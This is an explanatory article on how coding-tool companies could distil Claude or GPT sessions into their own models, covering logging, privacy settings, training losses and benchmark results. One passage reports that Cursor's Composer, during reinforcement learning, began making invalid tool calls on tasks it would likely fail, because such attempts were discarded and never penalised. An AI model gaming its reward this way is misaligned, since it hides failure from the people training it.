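# Training a coding tool's own model on user sessions run by Claude or GPT

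## What a coding session contains and who can record it

AI coding tools, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, let developers request software work in plain language, such as writing a function, explaining a file or fixing a failing test. The work is often done by a frontier language model from another company, the provider, which sells access to it. Anthropic provides Claude, and OpenAI provides GPT. The tool company builds the editor, the software that finds relevant code, and the harness, which gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results.

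A session is one stretch of work in a coding tool. A full record of a session shows, step by step, how Claude or GPT did a programming job, and a tool company that trains its own models could use it as training data. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The technique is not improper in itself, but disputes arise when the teacher and student belong to competitors.

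### The path of one request

When a developer using Claude in Cursor types "fix this failing test", the editor usually adds recently viewed files, the conversation so far and code fragments that look relevant, according to *安全*, the Chinese edition of Cursor's security page. The whole request goes first to Cursor's servers on Amazon's cloud, which forward it to the model provider. This happens even when developers enter their own API key, which bills requests to their account with the provider, because Cursor does its "final prompt building" on its own backend, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

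Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the finished prompt for Composer 2, a model that Cursor trained itself. The prompt contains a system message with standing instructions, the format for tool calls, information about recent files, the user's past messages and the current task. A prompt to Claude or GPT presumably looks much the same.

Claude relies on the harness to open files and run tests. It replies with text, perhaps a sentence of explanation followed by a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as "run this test". The harness carries out the instruction on the developer's machine or in an isolated environment, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to Claude. If a test fails, for example, Claude reads the error message, asks for the file it mentions, proposes an edit and asks to run the test again. When a reply contains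 no tool call, the turn ends and the developer looks at the result.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loop across 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026. The median session had 3 user turns, 15 model calls and 13 tool calls. The loop triggered 87% of the model calls without a new message from the user. Because each call sends the history again, the models processed more than 1,100 input tokens (words or pieces of words) for every output token, excluding hidden reasoning. The harness already needs the transcript during the session, so keeping it afterwards takes little extra engineering.

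### Who can keep a copy

Cursor's use of session data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, Cursor may store codebase data, prompts, editor actions and code snippets, and train its models on them. When it is on, Cursor promises not to train on customer data and says it runs a parallel set of servers for these users, on which ordinary logging functions do nothing. More than half of Cursor's users have the setting on, and team members get it by default, so the sessions available for training probably come disproportionately from individual developers.

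GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from April 24 the company would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and context from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out. The change did not apply to Business and Enterprise customers. The editor Zed, by contrast, does not retain prompts or code context by default, according to Zed's *AI Privacy*. A tool can also log sessions without recording their content. The telemetry that Liu and colleagues analysed held timings, token counts and tool names, but no prompts, code or model output. Such a log helps with running servers but can't be used to teach a student model to program.

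The provider also sees each prompt and each reply in readable form, but it often keeps neither. Most outside models in Cursor run under zero-data-retention agreements, which bar the provider from storing inputs or outputs. There are exceptions:

- Anthropic stores the inputs and outputs of its Claude Fable models for harm-prevention reviews, though not for training, according to Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance*.
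- The agreements do not cover developers who use their own API keys, as Cursor's *Privacy and data* points out; the provider's own policy applies to them.
- If an account dates from October 15, 2025 or later and has Privacy Mode off, prompts and limited telemetry may also go to the provider whose model the user picks.

Outside these cases, the tool company may hold a lasting copy of Claude's work while Anthropic holds none. Anthropic would then have little to compare against a suspect model later.

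People outside the tool companies can also have copies of sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, writes each session to the developer's disk, where McCanna inspected the files (*The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*). Add-on loggers such as SpecStory and Entire record sessions from several tools, and some developers publish the logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) draws on 20,574 such sessions. The largest public store comes from GitHub's cloud agent, which works on a repository without a developer at the keyboard. On public repositories, GitHub shows the agent's logs to anyone. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 of these sessions without asking any developer to opt in. Claude ran 56.4% of them and GPT 17.5%, and the model is unrecorded for another quarter. Anyone can therefore already download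 a large body of Claude transcripts produced on a rival company's product.

### What the record holds

A full record mixes the work of several authors. In the failing-test example it would look like this:

| Part of the record | In the example | Who or what wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool formats | How to edit files and run commands | The tool company |
| User's request | "Fix this failing test" | The developer |
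| Repository context | The test, the function under test, nearby code | Whoever wrote the codebase; the tool's software picks the extracts |
| Model messages and tool calls | An explanation of the fault, a command, an edit | The provider's model |
| Tool results | An error message, file contents, a passing test | The test runner, the shell and other programs |
| User's reaction | Acceptance, a correction, a change by hand | The developer |
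| Final commit (the change as saved to the project) | The repaired function | Developer and model, in varying shares |

Strictly speaking, only the model's messages and tool calls are teacher output. They form a trajectory when put in order with the result of each action. Trajectories can be long. Richards and colleagues counted an average of 45.6 tool calls per logged session. About 40% of the calls viewed, searched or edited files, and 37% ran shell commands.

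The user's reaction may be the most valuable part of a session that the model did not write, because it shows whether the work was any good. GitHub's list of training data includes the outputs users accepted or modified, along with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed Entire, which links each session to its commits and attributes every line to a human or an agent. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. Across the dataset, only 59.4% of agent-written code survived into a commit, and developers deleted most of the rest. These developers are early adopters who chose to publish their logs, and a language model labelled the pushback, so the exact rates may not hold for Cursor's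 customers. Still, a company that trained its model to imitate every session would include a lot of work that users had discarded.

The final commit is weak evidence of what the teacher can do unless the record shows who wrote each line. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and in 25% the human wrote all of it.

The tool company and the model provider also see different amounts of the developer's reaction to the model's code. If the developer types "that broke the login page", the provider receives the complaint in the next prompt. If the developer instead fixes the code by hand after the last model call and commits it, the provider may never see the fix. The company that makes the editor is well placed to see both.

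### What the record lacks

For each token it writes, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then selects one. At some point in the repair, Claude might have given 70% to one variable name and 25% to another. The session records only the chosen name, not the probabilities that would show the second name was a serious candidate.

Those probabilities are useful to a student model because they carry information about every alternative at every step. Cursor trained extra prediction layers for Composer 2 to match the main model's exact output distribution at each position, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Cursor could do this because it ran the main model itself, but a customer of a closed model usually cannot. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on Azure, listed token probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models in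 2025, and a later version of the page shows a sample GPT-5 response with the token probability field empty.

The second gap is the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. In the example, Claude would use it to weigh possible causes of the failure and rule out the wrong ones. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw text. Callers get either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. They also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they cannot read but which lets Claude continue from it on the next call. In his files, McCanna found a 600-character signature and no text where he expected reasoning. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens and returns only opaque or encrypted items.

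Some datasets, including AgentLogs, have a "reasoning" field. Anthropic's documentation implies that for Claude sessions this field holds summaries at best. A session reliably records what the model did, such as which file it opened first, what it did after an error, and when it stopped. The short visible explanations between steps reveal some of the thinking behind these actions, but it is hard to say how much.

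### From record to student

A tool company can build its student from a base model, an already trained model that the company trains further. For Composer 2, Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI.

In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce example outputs. It receives the developer's request, the code and the error message, and training adjusts it until it assigns a high probability to what the teacher wrote next. Recorded sessions suit this method because they already pair situations with responses.

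Reinforcement learning trains the student model on its own attempts. Lee Robinson of Cursor described the procedure in a late-2025 talk, documented in AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*. The model starts several times from the same query and code state, and takes different actions each time. The system scores the attempts and adjusts the model towards the better ones. No teacher has to supply the answer, although the problem could come from an old session. Composer 2 went through a short phase of supervised fine-tuning and a much larger phase of reinforcement learning. We can't tell from this whether its training used Claude or GPT outputs.

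### Direct and indirect distillation

In direct distillation, someone writes prompts to collect the answers for training. Anthropic accused three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It reported heavy volume in a few areas, repetitive structure and content that closely matched what is most useful for training. A prompt asking for careful data analysis looks harmless on its own, but suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it.

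Indirect distillation starts with outputs that a model produced for real users. The prompts come from paying customers who want help with their code, and the tool company would have bought the answers even if it never meant to train on them. The provider sees only ordinary use, since any copying happens later, inside the tool company, where the provider cannot observe it.

A collector who takes the indirect route cannot choose the tasks or ask the teacher for ten more solutions to an interesting one, and has to sort through vague requests and abandoned work. But that untidiness is also part of the attraction. Real users' requests tend to be larger and less fully explained than benchmark tasks, and their sessions contain many examples of a strong model coping with that. When Cursor built a test set from its own engineers' sessions, the median task description was 390 characters long, against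 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks it used for comparison, and the median change covered 181 lines, against 7 to 10.

### Why a tool company wants its own model

A tool company that resells a provider's model pays for usage it does not control. Liu and colleagues found that the average Copilot session made about 41 model calls, and one in ten made more than 100. Flat subscriptions are poorly suited to such variable usage. In June 2025 Cursor moved its $20-a-month plan from limits on the number of requests to limits on computing, and Willison (2025) noted at the time that the change confused many customers. Cursor reports that its own model, Composer 2, costs less to serve than providers charge for state-of-the-art models. This compares a cost with a price, so part of the difference is presumably the provider's margin, which the tool company would like to keep for itself.

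Speed was the reason Robinson stressed. He said the first Composer generated tokens about four times as fast as models of similar ability, which does not mean it finished whole tasks four times sooner. He also said a job of ten or twenty minutes is too slow for a developer to stay absorbed in and too short to walk away from. A company that can shape both the model and the harness has more ways to shorten the wait.

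Buying models from a competitor is also awkward for a tool company. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and OpenAI describes Codex CLI as its own coding agent. Both also supply models to companies with competing products, and set the price and terms. A tool company can rely less on these suppliers even if its own model is not as good as theirs. Robinson rated Composer slightly below the best Claude and GPT models of the time, and said he used GPT-5.1 Codex to write plans and Composer to carry them out.

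## How a session is turned into training data

Most published accounts of this process come from research groups that had a model generate coding sessions for training. A tool company that starts from its customers' sessions has messier data but needs the same steps. It logs the sessions, removes anything it isn't allowed to use, keeps the sessions that went well, converts them to the format its own model uses, and trains the model on them.

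The following session is invented, and its numbers are purely illustrative. A developer asks Claude to find out why an online shop sometimes applies a discount code twice. Claude takes 60 steps, each a reply followed by a tool result. The transcript comes to 180,000 tokens, counting each token once:

| Part of the transcript | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool formats from the tool company | 10,000 |
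| The developer's messages | 1,000 |
| File contents, search results and command output | 157,000 |
| Claude's messages and tool calls | 12,000 |

Claude proposes eight edits. The developer accepts six, rejects one with the complaint "this breaks gift cards", and rewrites one by hand. At the end the tests pass and the developer commits the fix.

### From log to training set

When a company logs a session, most of the extra work is capturing the developer's reactions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple way to do this for code completions, with a small change to the open-source coding tool Continue. The plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab to take a suggestion, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user edits something else. A good suggestion is therefore recorded as rejected if the developer spends more than ten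 seconds reading it.

Next the company removes the sessions of users who have opted out and searches the rest for passwords, access keys and personal details. Coding agents can easily bring these into the transcript. For example, if Claude opens a configuration file to see which payment service the shop uses, any secret key in that file becomes part of the transcript, and Claude may repeat the key in a later command.

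The company then has to decide which sessions are worth learning from. Researchers usually have tests for this. *Marathoner* (2026) describes running Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses and keeping only the runs that passed every test, which left 40,820, about a quarter of the attempts. Customers' sessions rarely come with tests of success, so a tool company has to use weaker signs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that Cursor tracks whether its own model's edits stay in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. The commit would count in the shop session's favor, and the gift-card complaint would count against it.

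Even a successful session can be a poor training example. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from 258,134 runs by an open model, of which 155,144 passed their tests. On one task, one passing run took 36 steps, while another took 73 and had many interrupted commands. The researchers scored the passing runs by their structure, for example whether the search narrowed over time and whether the agent tried something different after an error. Models trained on the top 1,024 runs did better than those trained on the bottom 1,024 or on a random selection.

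The remaining sessions then need converting, because harnesses use different formats. For example, one may represent an edit as a pair of old and new text, and another as a patch. *ZGCM-1* (2026) converted tool calls from several sources into the format its student would use, checked that every call had its matching result, and removed written instructions that contradicted the new format. *Agent Data Protocol* (2025) proposes a common format so that researchers don't have to write new conversion code for every dataset. Conversion is easier for a tool company if its student will work in the same harness that recorded Claude's sessions.

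A session can also be too long to train on. Li and colleagues kept only runs of up to 32,768 tokens that also met two minor conditions, which cut their 155,144 passing runs to 38,382. The shop session is more than five times that limit, though it would fit the 256,000-token window used for *Marathoner*. The harness may also have replaced early messages in such a long session with a summary to save space. If so, the company needs to know what text Claude was given at each step, because the right action can differ between the full history and the shortened one.

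### Imitating the trajectory

In the most direct use of a session, the student learns to write what Claude wrote. This is supervised fine-tuning, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the dominant way to distil closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, since it needs only their text. If the session's tokens in order are $z_1, \dots, z_N$, training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \,\log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

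Here $\theta$ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$ is the probability the student gives to token $z_i$ given the tokens before it. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if Claude wrote the token and 0 otherwise. A Claude-written token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if the student gives it 1%, so training changes the student most where Claude wrote tokens the student was unlikely to write.

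For the shop session, $N$ is 180,000 and the mask is 1 for 12,000 tokens, so the student reads the whole transcript but learns to produce only a fifteenth of it. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also keeps tool outputs in the context but excludes them from the loss. Without the mask, the student would mostly learn to predict file contents and error messages, which the harness will supply anyway. The mask also gives secrets some protection. The student isn't trained to reproduce a key in a configuration file, but it is trained to reproduce one that Claude copied into a command.

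A company can set the mask to 0 for Claude's mistakes as well. Suppose Claude used five of the 60 steps, containing 1,000 tokens of its text, to search the wrong part of the payment code. Masking them leaves 11,000 tokens in the loss. The student still has those steps in its context and learns how Claude recovered from them, but it isn't trained to produce them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train on failed runs, since most of their steps are sound.

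The student here is trained on Claude's own words, including words that have little to do with programming skill. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) measured this in web-browsing agents whose mistakes a stronger model had corrected. The student assigned a much lower probability to the teacher's reasoning text than to its own, while the corrected actions were closer to what it might have written. The actions that fixed the failure therefore accounted for only a few percent of the loss, and most of the training went toward matching the teacher's wording. Coding sessions don't include Claude's raw reasoning, so the imbalance may be smaller there, but the explanations between steps could have the same effect.

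*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains another weakness of imitation. The student trains only on situations that the teacher reached. If the student opens the wrong file at step 3, where Claude opened the right one, the session doesn't show how to recover. Each further mistake takes the student further from the situations it was trained on, and a 60-step task gives it many chances to make mistakes.

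### Learning from acceptances, rejections and edits

The developer's reactions to Claude's work are judgements that a company can train on. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows three ways to train on a single user edit. The company can fine-tune on the edited version, treat the edit as a preference for the new version over the old one, or measure how much the user changed and use that amount as a penalty.

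Take the edit that the shop's developer rewrote. Say Claude's version had 150 tokens and the developer replaced 40 of them. Fine-tuning on the developer's version would then teach the student 110 of Claude's tokens along with 40 human ones. A preference loss works differently:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

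The context $x$ is everything in the session up to the edit, $y^{+}$ is the developer's version and $y^{-}$ is Claude's. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model that the student is compared with, usually a copy of the student from before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly a given shift away from the reference counts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the student and the reference are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the developer's version by 2 and lowers that of Claude's by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to about 0.47.

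Tokens before the first change are the same in both versions, so they cancel out of the formula. The loss acts mainly on what the developer changed, and Claude's words serve mostly as an example of what to avoid. Misra and colleagues assume that the reference model itself wrote the original response. A tool company cannot use Claude as the reference because it cannot obtain Claude's probabilities. It can still run the method with a copy of the student as the reference, but the paper's theoretical results no longer apply directly.

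Plain acceptances and rejections fit this loss less well, because it needs two responses to the same context. The rejected gift-card edit has no such partner, since Claude wrote its next attempt after reading the complaint, which changed the context. The six accepted edits have no rejected counterparts. The company could train its model to imitate them, but that would make Claude's words training targets again.

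Single reactions can serve as rewards instead. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this for Tab, the Cursor model that suggests a developer's next edit. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

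Training on this reward therefore favours suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and silence otherwise.

This method requires the model in training to have made the suggestions itself, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version of Tab and collect new reactions, which takes one and a half to two hours. The same cycle takes about five hours for Composer. Reactions to Claude's edits can't be used this way, but they could train a separate model to predict how heavily users will edit a given piece of code, similar to the cost model that Misra and colleagues describe. This second model could then score the attempts of the model in training, which would receive only the scores and not Claude's text.

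Careless filtering is also risky when rewards come from live use. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

### Rebuilding the task as an environment

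A session also records a real problem: a request, the code as it stood at the time, and some evidence of what counted as a solution. A company can discard everything Claude did, restore the shop's code to its state before step 1, and give the student the same request. The student then makes its own attempts, and reinforcement learning maximises their average score:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; \tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, \tau) \,\big]$$

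Here $x$ is a task from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $\tau$ is one complete attempt by the student, made through the harness. The reward $r(x, \tau)$ scores the attempt, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tasks and attempts. To improve this average, the student tries each task $G$ times and training estimates the direction in which to move the parameters:

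$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar{r}) \sum_{t} m_{i,t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_{i,t} \mid z_{i,<t})$$

Attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, and $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward. The $t$-th token in that attempt is $z_{i,t}$, and the mask $m_{i,t}$ now marks the tokens that the student wrote. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ denotes the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest. Suppose the student tries the discount task eight times and passes three times. The average reward is 0.375, so training makes every student-written token in the three successes more likely, with weight 0.625, and those in the five failures less likely, with weight 0.375. If all eight attempts pass, every weight is zero and the task doesn't change the student.

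Cursor used a method of this family to train Composer 2, in environments that imitate Cursor sessions and offer the same tools. Many versions of the method also divide the weights by the spread of rewards within the group. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Cursor left out this step because the division magnifies trivial differences between attempts when all of them are equally correct.

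Turning a real session into such an environment is hard. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 11,260 recorded sessions and ended with 109 usable tasks, just under 1%. Fixed rules first removed sessions with too little interaction, too few code changes or no identifiable repository. A language model then screened out work that depended on things such as private credentials or live services. Finally, an agent restored the code at the right commit, worked out how to run it and wrote tests. The filters were deliberately strict, and a tool company with its users' code on its own servers might be able to use a larger share of sessions.

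The developer's later messages are another obstacle. Suppose the developer wrote "This breaks gift cards" in response to one of Claude's edits. If the student's edit doesn't affect gift cards, the complaint is false. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model play the user. After each of the new agent's turns, the model sends either a message or nothing, based on what the original developer wanted and what the agent has just done. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) applies a similar approach to 89 sessions and also records the conditions under which each of the user's wishes arose. Both teams built their systems to test agents, but a company could use the same methods for training.

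In principle, this method doesn't train the student on any of Claude's 12,000 tokens, but Claude's solution can still influence the scoring. Wu and colleagues let the model that writes their marking criteria consult the code change from the original session. If Claude's fix for the shop also happened to round prices down, and the company wrote its tests to match, the student would earn its reward by rounding down too.

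The company also can't save computing time by treating Claude's old session as one of the student's attempts, because the formula needs text that the student produced and the probabilities it assigned to that text. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a transcript of the student's own work may be inadequate. Harnesses rewrite and shorten the history between calls, so converting the saved text back into tokens may not give the sequence that the model produced. The paper's system records the tokens and probabilities as the model generates them.

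### Grading and cleaning with a frontier model

Claude or GPT can also help prepare the data. Slinko and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet label each step in 5,000 coding runs as good, unnecessary or harmful, for $660, about 13 cents a run. They then masked the harmful steps in failed runs. On 444 steps that the researchers had labelled by hand, Claude caught only 28% of the harmful ones. Adding the masked failures to the successful runs still raised the student's success rate from 30.9% to 32.2%.

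For the shop session, such a grader would read all 180,000 tokens and return 60 labels. The labels would determine which of the 12,000 tokens the student learns to imitate, but the student would not train on any of the grader's own text.

*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 as a more detailed grader, mostly for mathematics. GPT-5.2 compares several of its own answers with the student's attempts, writes weighted criteria, and checks each attempt against them. An attempt's reward is the share of the total weight it earns. For the discount bug, the criteria might be that the discount applies only once (weight 5), that gift cards still work (4) and that the change includes a test (1). An attempt that fixes the bug and adds a test but breaks gift cards would earn 0.6. The student trains only on its own text and the resulting score, not on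 GPT-5.2's answers.

This changes if the frontier model rewrites the data. In Ishmam and Marino's method, the teacher finds the first mistake in one of the student's failed attempts and rewrites the reasoning, notes and actions from that point on. The student then learns to reproduce the rewritten text. The researchers have the teacher imitate samples of the student's writing to reduce the influence of its own wording, but the teacher still writes the new text.

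Grading and rewriting both require new requests to the provider. Unlike those in the recorded session, these requests serve no customer, and the provider receives them directly.

### Why on-policy distillation needs more than a log

Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own attempts, but a pass or fail at the end of 60 steps gives little information about which step went wrong. Imitation gives guidance on every token, but only for the steps the teacher took. On-policy distillation gives guidance on every token of the student's own attempts. "On-policy" means that the model being trained writes the training text.

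The student first makes an attempt. The teacher then reads it and, without writing anything, returns the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Training reduces the average gap between the two models:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(z_t \mid z_{<t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $z_t$ is the next token in the student's attempt, and $z_{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the student opens the wrong payment file, assigning 60% probability to the token that selects it, where the teacher would have assigned 1%. The gap at that token is about 4.1, and training lowers the token's probability at that point. Thinking Machines cites a result from the team behind the Qwen models in which this method took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

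A log of Claude's sessions can't supply the second term in that formula because it doesn't include Claude's probabilities. Adding them wouldn't be enough, because the log would still cover only the situations Claude reached, and the student's attempt soon reaches different ones. The company would need to run Claude on each new attempt and get its probabilities, which a closed model's provider doesn't normally offer. The two models may also split text into tokens differently, so that their probabilities can't be compared token by token.

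Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a partial way around this in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained a second model to tell GPT-5-Chat's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that looked like GPT's. This method works from stored text. But they first fine-tuned the student on GPT's answers, so it still trained directly on the teacher's words. They also tested the method only on chat with answers of up to 1,536 tokens, far shorter than the shop session.

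A student model can also be its own teacher. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, when Composer 2.5 made a local mistake in training, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. The model with the hint then served as teacher for the same model without it. Cursor runs the model itself, so it has all the probabilities this method needs. The post does not say who or what wrote the hints. If a frontier model wrote them, the student would be learning indirectly from that model's judgement.

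## How much ability passes to the trained model

A model can learn a lot from records of another model's coding work. In one experiment, a small open model solved 7% of a set of real software problems before training on about 5,000 of Claude's trajectories, and 40% afterward. Claude solved 58%. It is harder to say how much a tool company would gain today, because the company can start from a much better base model and its records lack Claude's raw reasoning.

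Most of these experiments use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. The model must change the code to resolve a bug report or request from GitHub. A task counts as solved if the tests that used to fail now pass and no other test breaks (*SERA*, 2026). Passing does not prove that a fix is good. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) cites audits in which weak tests, or reports that gave away the answer, inflated the scores. Results also depend on the harness, so the most reliable comparison is between scores before and after training in the same study.

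### Experiments with coding trajectories

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,438 tasks built from 11 Python projects that are not in SWE-bench. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted tasks from this set and produced 491 successful runs, averaging about 19 turns each. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, was then trained on these runs. Training roughly tripled its score on SWE-bench Verified and raised its score from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks. Some of the gain came from the model getting stuck less often. Before training, it got stuck repeating the same action in 29.4% of the Verified tasks.

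*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made tasks more cheaply by introducing bugs into working code, producing 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at some of these tasks, and 36% succeeded. The researchers kept at most three successful runs per task, because too many runs of easy tasks made the student worse. Training the same Qwen student on the remaining 5,016 runs closed about two-thirds of the gap between it and Claude. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) later retested the trained student and got 36.4% instead of 40.2%, so a difference of a few points between studies may mean little.

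Later projects used open models as teachers and collected far more data. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) used 300,000 trajectories in which the teacher could not run the code, followed by 13,000 in which it could. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 trajectories from GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

| Study | Teacher | Student | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified before | After |
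|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* | Qwen3-Coder-480B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 313,000 | about 7% in the two studies above | 62.2% |
| Raoof and colleagues | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | 29.1% | 54.0% |

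The later scores are higher partly for reasons other than more data. When Yang and colleagues trained on just 500 trajectories from teachers similar to Pan's, their student reached 28.2%, compared with 20.6% for Pan's student. The tasks and the harness presumably account for most of that difference. Raoof and colleagues tested the effect of the tasks directly by having the same teacher generate trajectories from 95 sources of tasks. The resulting students scored from 0% to 32% on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified.

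It is unclear whether training on tasks from real customers gives a tool company a better model. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which raised a Qwen3 model's score from 22.0% to 64.0%, argues that real tasks teach more than synthetic ones. It found that training on SWE-smith's synthetic tasks gave slightly worse results than training on the smaller SWE-Gym set. But SWE-smith ranked first among the 95 sources that Raoof and colleagues tested. They also found that collecting more trajectories from the same tasks stopped helping somewhere above 30,000, while rewording the tasks to add variety led to further gains, and a popular coding tool would already receive many varied requests.

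The quality and format of the trajectories matter too. *From Patches to Trajectories* found that models trained on only 1,800 carefully curated trajectories scored up to 10.8 points higher than models trained on trajectories filtered in the ordinary way, by test results. *ZGCM-1* found that an agent performed substantially worse if the tool formats in its training data differed from those it encountered in use. It also found that training on agent work alone made the model worse at following instructions, so sessions work better as part of a broader mix.

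### The strongest model may not be the best teacher

Raoof and colleagues also compared five teachers by training a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, on about 10,000 trajectories from each. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five on the benchmarks but produced the weakest student, which solved 21.7% of the 100-task sample. The students trained on GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 trajectories solved 28.0% and 33.3%.

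Hidden reasoning may be part of the explanation. GLM and Kimi are open models, so researchers can record their full output, including their reasoning. OpenAI hides GPT's reasoning, so the student has to copy its actions without most of the thinking behind them. The experiment did not test this separately, and GPT-5.3-Codex may differ from the others in ways that make it harder to imitate. Its student still seems to have learned something, since Qwen3-8B solved only 13.2% of the full benchmark before this training.

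This also affects how far the earlier Claude results apply to current sessions. The harness Yang and colleagues used prompts the model to write out a thought before each action, and the student was trained on those thoughts too. Today's Claude sessions lack the raw reasoning, so the same number of sessions might teach a student less than in 2025, although newer Claude models also have more skill to pass on.

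### Copying style without ability

Early research on imitating commercial models was much less encouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Most of the answers came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, so the study was an early test of indirect distillation.

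The students picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and its habit of using lists, and crowd workers rated about 70% of their answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But their scores on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving did not improve, and some fell. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

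A narrower experiment in the same paper worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and training on these raised the same model's score from 20% to 27%. Using a larger base model helped more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its ability in its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly helps it use what it already knows.

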